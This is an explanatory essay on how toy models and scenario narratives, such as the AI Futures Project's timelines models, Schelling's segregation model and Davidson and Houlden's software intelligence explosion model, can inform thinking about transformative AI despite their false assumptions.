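# The value of simplified models and scenario narratives for thinking about transformative AI

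## What are toy models and scenarios, and how do they differ from forecasts?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. People who want to prepare for it have no earlier case to study, and their data cover only a few years of fast-changing systems. Many of them therefore use drastic simplifications, such as mathematical models with a handful of quantities and written stories about how events might go. Both are often wrong when read as predictions. Whether they are still worth having depends on what people use them for.

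### Basic terms

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016 for AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says that most readers imagine something much smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Even grave effects of AI can fail to meet this standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which might irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments but would still be a much smaller change than an industrial revolution.

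Timelines are estimates of when a given AI capability will arrive, and they change a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has published his for years. In 2018 he gave even odds that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive by about 2070. By the end of 2022 that date was 2027, and in January 2026 it was the end of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

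Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Someone can expect later timelines than a model predicts and still expect a faster takeoff. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, expected full automation of coding about a year and a half later than their group's model predicted. But he expected expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier than the model, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

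Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted upward for improvements in algorithms. Suppose a new training method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a level of ability that used to take 10²⁶. A training run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method then counts as 10²⁶ in effective compute. The adjustment can vary with the measure of ability used. One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled human.

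### One question, three kinds of answer

Toy models, forecasts and scenarios can give very different kinds of answer to the same question, such as when AI will automate programming. The AI Futures Project makes this question precise with a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

A toy model is a deliberately simple model that leaves out or falsifies most details to isolate a few relations. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) presents one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1, which the model assumes doubles at regular intervals. The predicted arrival time of Automated Coder then depends on three numbers: the uplift today (U₀), the doubling time (d)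 and the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives (U*).

time to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U* − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1)]

In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

Nobody involved believes that the doubling time is constant. In the group's full model it shrinks as the milestone approaches, and growth in computing power and the research workforce also matters. But the toy version makes it easy to see which inputs affect the date most. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the value that the full model implies, delays the milestone by only three and a half months, while lowering today's uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays it by almost a year. The 1.2 figure is the top of the range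 that the evaluation organisation METR measured in a study of programmers, though METR thought its own result was biased downward. So two people who disagree about the date would do better to argue about how much AI helps programmers now than about what full automation means.

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and can be scored against events. One of the update's three forecasters gave Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The full model's output was higher, at 70% and nearly 90%, and the forecaster lowered it for reasons that included unknown gaps in the model. A model's output is usually one input to a forecast, and the forecaster is responsible for the final number. The forecast is also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down and the milestone has not arrived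 by 2035, the forecast cannot be scored, which is a drawback of attaching conditions.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, whether or not its author thinks it likely. Here is an invented example about the same question. In late 2027, managers at an AI company notice that their engineers no longer write code and mostly settle disputes between AI agents, so they freeze hiring. Managers at a rival company, afraid of falling behind, let their own agents change training code without review, and a fault goes unnoticed for six weeks. The government learns about the fault from a newspaper. The scenario includes details that the three-parameter model can't represent, such as the rival's fear and the government's late discovery, but it doesn't assign a probability to these events. If no company ever drops its reviews, that refutes the scenario only if its author offered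 it as a prediction.

*AI 2027*, the month-by-month narrative that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, falls between a scenario and a forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the aim was to be as plausible as possible given the level of detail. He said that a vague account is more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely.

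Specialists in futures studies use "scenario" a little more strictly. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions to see what they share. In their composite definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future that concerns outside forces and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Writers on AI often publish a single story instead of a set, which makes it easier for readers to mistake the story for a forecast.

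### Modal and median dates

Many public arguments about when transformative AI will arrive come from confusing a forecast's modal date with its median date. The modal date is the most likely one, while the median has half the probability on either side. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but distributions over AI dates are usually lopsided, with a long tail of late possibilities. One reason, which the AI Futures Project gave in a reader exchange, is that growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows in later years, so the chance of arrival spreads over more years.

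| Year of arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| 2031 | 9% | 66% |
| 2032 | 7% | 73% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, because no other single year has as much as 20%. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with this forecast can call 2028 the most likely year and still think there is a 70% chance that the event happens later or never.

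This happened to *AI 2027*. The year in the title was close to the team's modal year for the start of takeoff, but Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when the story came out. In early 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old mode with a newer model's output and reported a long delay. A comparison of medians shows that Kokotajlo's date for expert-level AI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The newspapers were right about the direction, and the change was still large for nine months. By April his median for the separate Automated Coder milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

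A third way to summarise the model's output is to set every input to its median value and work out the date, as in the 21-month calculation above. The result can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated runs in which the inputs vary together.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

One common way to sort scenarios is by the question the user wants answered. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) distinguishes predictive scenarios (what will happen?), exploratory ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can a specific target be reached?). The article includes the predictive category because many practitioners use the word "scenario" that way, but acknowledges that the pioneers of the method would have objected. The main schools of scenario planning divide along much the same lines. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford describes one school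 based on probability, one on plausibility and one on preference.

AI scenarios fall into all three categories. *AI 2027* is largely predictive, because its authors set it near the year they thought most likely and have since graded it against events.

*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) is a clear example of using scenarios to explore possible futures. The study asked 119 residents of the European Union, a mix of news consumers, content creators and technology developers, to write stories of about 300 words about generative AI harming the news environment five years in the future. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot. The best tenth, judged on creativity, specificity, believability and plausibility but not accuracy, earned a small bonus. The researchers wanted to map harms that experts might overlook, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much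 whether any one story comes true.

Normative scenarios start from a target and work back to the present, which planners call backcasting. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* seems to be one, judging by its title and the modelling behind it. For that project, the group extended its takeoff model, which can now estimate what would happen if policy reduced the computing power available for AI development. A single work can also mix the types, for instance by predicting events up to a crisis and then exploring several ways out of it.

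### From nuclear war to AI

The scenario method began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett 2014) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some much better than others. The humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", Hollywood's former word for a screenplay, because it sounded more dignified. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized telling a story rather than forecasting. In 1967 he defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events built for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points" (quoted in Aligica, *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios*).

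The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) dates the first steps to a long-range energy survey in 1967. Experimental scenarios followed in 1971 and a full set of six in 1972, which prepared managers for an event like the 1973 oil crisis. Until then, Shell had relied on a planning system that projected six years ahead. Wack, who ran the scenario work, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers had unconsciously designed that system for a world of "more of the same". He criticized most scenarios almost as strongly, because asking what happens if oil costs $20 a barrel, and then if it costs $40, gives a manager two forecasts instead of one and no better understanding of what drives the price.

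Written scenarios about transformative AI have become a genre since about 2019. Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" is the direct predecessor of *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write the later scenario, says that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's post could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed.

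### What the exercises are for, and how they can fail

Defenders of toy models and scenarios make three separate claims for them, most of which already appear in *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967).

One use of toy models and scenarios is to structure thought. Kahn argued that a scenario forces an analyst to deal with details and dynamics that abstract discussion lets people avoid. The uplift model similarly replaces a disagreement about a date with one about three numbers.

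Toy models and scenarios also locate turning points, meaning parameter values or events at which the course of a model or story changes in kind. Kahn wrote of "branching points dependent upon critical choices", and models can have them too. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. If the curve levels off at exactly 100%, it never quite reaches that level, so humans always remain better at some important tasks and Automated Coder never arrives. If the ceiling is even slightly above 100%, the curve passes 100% on a definite date. The group assumes the higher ceiling based on a judgement from outside the model, because it finds permanent human superiority at some coding tasks unrealistic.

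Proponents also claim that scenarios suggest futures nobody had considered. Kahn thought scenarios were one of the best remedies for "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the future as the present with small changes. He also warned against considering only plausible futures, because history often takes courses that observers would have called implausible beforehand.

An exercise can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, and it can do any of them while failing as a forecast. A forecast can fail in several ways, including getting the date wrong, as when an event comes two years late, or getting the size wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction about the time horizon of AI on software tasks was already clearly too low by early March. When a quantity grows steadily, an error in date is also an error in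 size. If AI's contribution to coding doubles every five months, a forecast that runs five months early is also too high by a factor of two.

Getting the mechanism wrong is a different kind of error. Wack cites a review of leading American economic forecasters, who did not foresee the recession of the mid-1970s and, even once they could see it, mistook its cause and called it an "energy spasm". A model can also get the date right and the mechanism wrong. Suppose Automated Coder does arrive in the spring of 2028, as the toy model predicts, but through one sudden advance after a year without progress. The model's account of steady doubling would be false, and anyone who had planned to watch the trend for warning would have had none.

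Cornelius and colleagues hold that identifying the driving forces and explaining how they work matters most in a scenario, and that accuracy about events and prices is secondary. Kahn likewise responded to the charge that scenarios mislead by saying that they are "not used as a predictive device". This view is partly right, because a planner who identifies the right forces but gets the year wrong can still prepare. It is also convenient for people who write scenarios, because a claim to have found the right forces is much harder to check than a date and is easy to make once the outcome is known.

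## How can a model with false assumptions teach anything?

All models leave things out, so showing that a model is false doesn't settle whether it is useful. It is harder to explain how people can learn about the world from a description they know is wrong. Biologists, economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades. One of their standard examples is a model of racial segregation that can be run with coins on a tabletop.

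### Schelling's segregation model

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) asked whether people who are willing to live in mixed neighbourhoods could still end up in separate ones. He imagined a population of two colours in which everyone wants at least a certain share of their neighbours to be their own colour. People take turns, and anyone whose neighbourhood falls short moves to the nearest spot that has that share, without considering what the others will do next.

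This invented example follows his rules. Eight people, four As and four Bs, sit at a round table. Each counts the two nearest people on each side as neighbours and wants at least two of those four to share their letter. If As and Bs alternate, everybody has exactly two and nobody moves. Then the fourth and fifth people swap seats.

| Stage | Seating, clockwise | Discontented people |
|---|---|---|
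| Before the swap | A B A B A B A B | 0 |
| After the swap | A B A A B B A B | 4 |
| After one move | A A A B B B A B | 2 |
| After two moves | A A A B B B B A | 0 |

The B in the second seat moves first, passing two As to sit next to the pair of Bs. This satisfies two of the other discontented people, but it takes a neighbour away from the B in the last seat, who had been content. Next, the A who is stuck among the Bs moves past that last B and joins the other As. Everyone is now content, and the table has split into a block of four As and a block of four Bs. Nobody wanted the split, and the alternating arrangement would have suited them all just as well.

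Schelling ran a larger version with 70 people, 35 of each colour, placed in a line in random order. Each person wanted at least half of their neighbours, counting four on either side, to share their colour. At the start, 26 people were discontented. After they had taken their turns to move, eight others were discontented, and once those eight had taken theirs, everybody was content. The line now consisted of six single-colour blocks averaging about 12 people. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours shared their colour, although nobody had asked for more than 50%, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour of the other colour.

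He then moved to a grid with some empty squares and varied the share of similar neighbours that people wanted. Like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, and by more than 4 to 1 when they wanted half. The model's assumptions don't make it obvious that segregation would rise so steeply between about 35% and 50%.

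### What the model establishes

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can produce strong segregation, but not that they did so in Chicago or anywhere else. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, but he did not claim that either was less powerful than individual choice. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in America.

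We also can't use the model to infer people's motives from a segregated map. In another of Schelling's grid experiments, people wanted three neighbours like themselves and didn't care about the other colour. About 75% of neighbours ended up alike, close to the result when people insisted on not being outnumbered.

Philosophers call this kind of result a how-possibly explanation, because it describes how something could come about and leaves open whether it did. A how-actually explanation identifies what really produced it. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which do not. A Newtonian model of the sun and a single planet, both treated as points, is embedded, and physicists know from the theory roughly how much the missing planets matter. Reutlinger and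 colleagues argue that embedded models can give how-actually understanding under certain conditions, while important autonomous models are sometimes best read as giving only how-possibly understanding.

Schelling's model is autonomous. The models of AI races and of a software intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving its own software) are also autonomous, because nobody has a well-confirmed theory of AI progress to embed them in.

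We learn little from a how-possibly explanation if nobody doubted the possibility. Almost any outcome follows from some set of assumptions, so a modeller who works back from the outcome will usually find a set that produces it. Schelling's result was useful because it refuted a common view. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) reconstructs that view as the assumption that sharp segregation must come from either deliberate policy or a strong wish to live apart, so one counterexample was enough to refute it. Schelling's later claim, which Sugden quotes, was modest: "We can at least persuade ourselves that certain mechanisms could work".

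### Learning from where a model fails

Biologists also use false models because a faithful one would not help them. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a realistic model of several interacting and evolving species would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time couldn't have solved the equations, and even if they had, the answer would have been a mass of symbols with no meaning for the biologist. Faster computers have made such equations easier to solve, but they haven't made the answer more meaningful.

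Levins concluded that modellers can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists give up generality. They measure what matters for one stock of fish over a short period to make testable predictions about it. Physicists who take up ecology tend to give up realism, using exact equations for predators and prey that omit time lags and much else. Levins preferred to give up precision. He would assume only that a curve rises or bends in a certain direction, and accept conclusions of the form "more of this leads to more of that".

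Schelling gave up realism and was careful about what he claimed as a result. He wrote that his numerical results "refer exclusively to an artificial checkerboard", though he thought that comparisons between them, such as the effect of shrinking a minority, might carry over to the real world to some extent. The 81.5% is therefore not an estimate of anything outside the model. The same caution applies to a date worked out from three round numbers, like the spring of 2028 in the coding-uplift model.

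In *Wimsatt, in False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, errors become a source of knowledge in their own right.

 His main example is the mapping of genes in fruit flies. By 1913 geneticists knew that some pairs of traits tend to be inherited together, and that each pair comes apart at its own characteristic rate. Alfred Sturtevant assumed that genes sit in a line along the chromosome and that matching chromosomes swap segments, so that genes further apart separate more often. If gene B lies between A and C, the separation rates should then add up:

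rate(A, C) = rate(A, B) + rate(B, C)

For genes close together they did. For genes further apart, the rate for A and C fell short of the sum, and the shortfall grew with distance. The simple equation was wrong, but the pattern of its errors pointed to the cause. When two swaps happen between A and C, the second undoes the first, and an observer who looks only at A and C counts no swap at all. J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1919 what the observed rate R should be if swaps happen at random, where D is the average number of swaps between the two genes:

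R = ½ × (1 − e^(−2D))

At a distance of 0.05 this gives 0.048, almost the same as simple addition, but at 0.5 it gives only 0.32. The assumption that swaps occur at random was also false. Sturtevant had already found fewer double swaps than chance would produce, and proposed that one swap prevents others nearby. The mismatch between each false model and the data revealed something nobody had been looking for.

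According to Wimsatt, a false model can teach us something only if the modeller can trace an error to a particular part of it. He thinks models that just leave something out or idealise it are the most productive, and that those with a thoroughly wrong picture of what exists rarely help. His condition is hard to meet when a model describes something that has never happened, because until it does, people can find errors only in the parts they can already measure, such as how much AI helps with coding today.

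### From the model to the world

Sugden, an economic theorist, worried that he and his colleagues might only be playing a game. He compared their models to chess, which began as a model of war but no longer tells players anything about it. Strictly, Schelling showed only that people would become segregated if they came in two colours, lived on a checkerboard and moved by certain rules. Deduction alone can't extend that result to a real city such as Baltimore. That takes an inductive leap, and Sugden distinguishes three that a reader might make.

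| Inference | What the reader must know about the world | What the reader concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The cause and the effect are both present | The cause produced the effect |
| Prediction | The cause is present | The effect will be present |
| Abduction | The effect is present | The cause is at work |

Abduction is weak in Schelling's case, because his own experiments produced similar patterns from different motives. Explanation is risky wherever other causes could have produced the effect on their own. Prediction fails if something outside the model counteracts the cause. But only prediction can be used for an event that lies wholly in the future, because the other two start from an effect that has already occurred.

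Sugden answers that inferring from a model to the real world is safer when the model describes a credible world, meaning one that could be real given what people know about how causes work. He compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters never existed but behave as such people would. He also points out that people readily apply findings about Baltimore to Cleveland, and asks whether Cleveland's geography is really more like Baltimore's than like that of Schelling's checkerboard. Perhaps it isn't, but the two cities share a national history of laws, lending and income differences, which Schelling left out.

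Readers can also infer too much from a credible model. Sugden takes Schelling's model as some reason to think that the extent of segregation in real cities doesn't vary with the strength of people's preferences. Schelling's 1971 grid experiments suggest otherwise, since the ratio of like to unlike neighbours more than doubled when the share of like neighbours that people demanded rose from a third to a half. A model's credibility is a reason to take its hypothesis seriously, but we still need evidence from the world to decide whether the hypothesis is true.

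### Robustness analysis

Robustness analysis is the main technical reply to the charge that a model describes only itself. It means changing a model's assumptions and checking whether the result still holds. Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all give the same result, it probably comes from the shared assumption.

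One of his examples fails the check. A standard equation for population growth can be used to argue that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. Levins traced this to a quirk of the equation, in which a high r also speeds up the crash when a population is too large. Nobody had intended that when they defined r. Adding predators that remove a fixed proportion p of the population can reverse the result. The population then settles at

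K × (1 − p ÷ r)

where K is the number that the environment can support. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives a population of 500, and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800. Faster growth now means more animals.

Schelling's result does better, though not perfectly. Blocks still formed when he changed the random starting order, the order of moves and the size of the neighbourhood. But when he supposed that people also disliked having too many neighbours of their own colour, the blocks gave way to more intricate mixed patterns, with the minority sometimes strung out in lines. So the result depends on people not minding a neighbourhood entirely of their own colour, and a critic can check whether that is true. The result may also depend on population size. American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* leaves open whether segregation in a popular computer version of the model becomes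 certain or vanishes as the population grows without limit.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, criticised Levins on both trade-offs and robustness. The argument from robustness does have a gap. If several models agree and one of them is true, their common result is true, but if all of them are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. For example, ten models of a city that all leave out landlords may agree on a result that holds only without landlords. *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, a reply to the critics, defends robustness analysis in that field as "if not confirmation, then something near enough". That seems fair where the models are independent and the shared assumption has evidence behind it. Models of transformative AI often come from a small group of people who read one another's work, so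 their agreement counts for less.

### Purposes and chameleons

Another reply to critics is the adequacy-for-purpose view, which holds that a model should be judged by whether it serves a stated use, not by its overall accuracy. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) treats fitness for purpose as one of several rival ideas of what makes a model good, alongside accurate representation and relevant similarity. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes an example from climate science. Scientists gave some models in a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept using them to estimate certain other variables.

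Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen purposes other than prediction, including explaining things and guiding data collection. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) objects that playing down prediction goes against centuries of scientific practice. Plate tectonics shows that both have a point. It explains earthquakes without letting geologists date the next one, but it does predict where earthquakes will cluster. If an explanation made no predictions at all, researchers could not tell it apart from its rivals.

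The freedom to choose a purpose is also easy to abuse. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions there uncritically. According to Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, the process starts with a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to relate to the world and whose assumptions aren't absurd enough to be dismissed at once. Suppose a city official cites Schelling's model to argue that laws against housing discrimination are pointless. A critic replies that the model contains no landlords or lenders. The official answers that it is only a thought experiment, but cites it against the laws again the next week. By switching between these two uses, the official avoids ever having to defend the model's assumptions.

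Pfleiderer rejects the usual defences of this practice, including the claims that we should never judge a model by its assumptions and that all models deserve equal standing until a definitive test. Both defences are especially weak for unprecedented events. We can perhaps accept odd assumptions in a model with a long record of good predictions, but a model of something that has never happened has no record, so its assumptions are most of what we can check.

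Stating a model's purpose in advance keeps the official from dodging objections, because a model offered as a guide to policy then has to be defended as one. This helps less when other people use the model. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that judging by purpose can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. People also reuse theoretical models that others built, and anyone who uses one for a new purpose has to justify it again for that purpose.

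### When a false model supports a true conclusion

A reader can put the following conditions to any model.

1. The conclusion is no stronger than the evidence allows. "This could happen" needs only assumptions that could hold together in the real world. "This happened because of that" also needs evidence that the cause was present and that other causes don't account for the effect. "This will happen" needs evidence that the cause is or will be present and that nothing outside the model will cancel it.
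2. If the conclusion is only that something could happen, some informed person had a reason to deny it.
3. Someone has changed the assumptions one at a time and found out which of them produce the conclusion, and there is evidence for those assumptions from outside the model.
4. The conclusion survives when different simplifications replace the false ones, including simplifications that a critic would choose.
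5. If the conclusion is about an actual case, the factors left out are too weak in that case to reverse it or to make the model's cause irrelevant.
6. The person using the model has said what it is for, and what would count against it, before anyone objects.

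## What can a toy model show about turning points in AI progress?

Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, progress might keep accelerating until something stops it, or it might jump once and then slow down. A toy model can show what the outcome depends on, though it can't predict which will happen. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, presents one such model. Its core simulation is four lines of arithmetic, and a reader can do the first few steps by hand.

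### The feedback loop

The model begins when an AI company deploys systems that can do all of its research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. These systems improve the company's software, which here means algorithms, training data and everything else that makes AI better except more computing power. Better software supplies more research labour, which improves the software again. Computing power, or compute, stays fixed throughout.

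Leaving out some constants, the model consists of three statements (∝ means "is proportional to"):

growth of S per day ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L ∝ S

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is labour and C is compute available for experiments. The exponents determine how quickly returns diminish. With λ at 0.6, doubling research input raises the pace of progress by only about half, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. With α at 0.5, labour and compute count equally. β, at 0.25, represents ideas getting harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more work than the last.

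Because C is fixed and L rises with S, the three statements combine into one: the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). If λα is greater than β, software grows faster the better it gets. If λα is smaller, growth slows down as software improves. The paper expresses the comparison as a ratio:

r = λα ÷ β = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2

This ratio also answers a question that researchers can study with historical data: when the total labour ever spent on software research doubles, how many times does software double? From r and a second number, p, which equals λα and so is 0.3 here, comes the rule that drives the simulation:

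next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

### Working out the first doublings

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation at first makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. If r is 1.2, the exponent in the rule is 0.3 × (0.833 − 1), or −0.05, and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, the exponent is 0.075 and each doubling takes 5.3% more time.

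| Doubling | Days if r = 1.2 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Second | 11.0 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Third | 10.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Fourth | 10.3 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Fifth | 9.9 | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| All five | 53.3 | 57.0 | 63.5 |

The three columns are nearly the same for the first two months, but the twentieth doubling comes after 167 days for r = 1.2 and 391 days for r = 0.8. If the rule held forever, the doubling times for r = 1.2 would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would happen within 335 days. This could not happen in any finite period with r at 1 or below. So r = 1 is a turning point, above which growth accelerates without limit and below which it slows down.

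Software can't improve without limit, so the paper adds a ceiling. Each doubling of software subtracts a fixed amount from r, which reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. Progress stops accelerating well before that, as soon as r falls below 1. If r starts at 1.2, this happens after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

The ceiling also changes how much the turning point matters. The paper's middle estimate puts the ceiling 11 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. The paper also assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so one year of progress corresponds to eight doublings of software and the ceiling is 88 doublings away. With these numbers, the rule gives about 35 doublings in the first year if r starts at 1.2, or a little over four years of progress. If r starts at 0.8, it gives about 17 doublings, or two years of progress. So a company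 that starts below the turning point would still see AI improve about twice as fast as before. Most of that comes from the eightfold speed-up, which is an input to the model, not a result.

### Where the probabilities come from

Nobody knows the inputs, so Davidson and Houlden give each one a range.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
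| r when the simulation starts | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws inputs at random from these ranges many times and records how often each outcome occurs. About 60% of runs produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20% produce at least ten years of progress. Within four months, the figures are about 40% and 10%.

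The paper warns that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". It puts more weight on the looser finding that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been, and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. The last part follows almost directly from the ceiling, because 30 years of progress can't fit into one year if at most 16 are left.

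The paper also gives a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump, but this figure follows from the range chosen for r, which shows how much a simulation's results can depend on its inputs. The simulation draws r uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. On that scale, 58% of the range lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

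The middle value of the range starts from a measurement of computer-vision software, whose efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the research workforce. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 3 because experiments won't get more compute. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers won't have ever-larger hardware to explore, and finally to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Each step is a reasonable judgement, but changing any one of them can change the answer. For the first adjustment, the paper used a factor of 2, but one of its two sources of evidence suggested 1.7 and the other 2.5. If every other step stays the same, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.02, and a factor of 2.5 gives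 1.5.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects central estimates ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. So the model identifies a quantity worth measuring, but the measurements so far don't establish whether it is above or below 1.

### Changing the assumptions

The turning point follows from the three statements by algebra, and nobody disputes that derivation. Critics can ask whether the turning point still occurs when the statements change.

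The model probably underestimates the speed of progress because it holds compute fixed, when companies would keep buying chips. The paper also assumes that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing, check that it is safe or assess legal risks, which biases the estimate toward faster progress, but neither assumption removes the turning point.

Changing a less visible assumption could remove it. Elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and the formula for R sets it at exactly 1 for labour and compute, so more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though with diminishing returns. Suppose labour grows 900-fold, compute doesn't grow, and both start with equal weight. Research input then grows 30-fold with an elasticity of 1 and 240-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra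 labour can make it more than double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for runaway growth in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must exceed β, which it easily does with Forethought's middle values (0.6 against 0.25). If the elasticity is exactly 1, λα must exceed β, which it barely does (0.3 against 0.25). If it is below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

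Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and compute prices of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they assumed that research depends on the total amount of compute, and a figure indistinguishable from zero when they assumed that it depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. With 27 data points, some of them rough guesses, they could not say which assumption is right. Davidson and Houlden call their choice of 1 for the elasticity an important assumption, but their simulation never varies it, so the 60% and 20% don't reflect this uncertainty.

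The authors did vary the scenario around the loop. In one variant, the company has to keep training new AI from scratch and uses part of each software gain to shorten the training runs. The results hardly change. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays near 60%, but the chance of ten years' progress nearly doubles, to 32%. The authors say that their conclusion holds in both variants. That is true for three years' progress, but the results for ten years' progress are weak support, although part of the rise comes from the higher values of r and of the ceiling that they chose for this variant.

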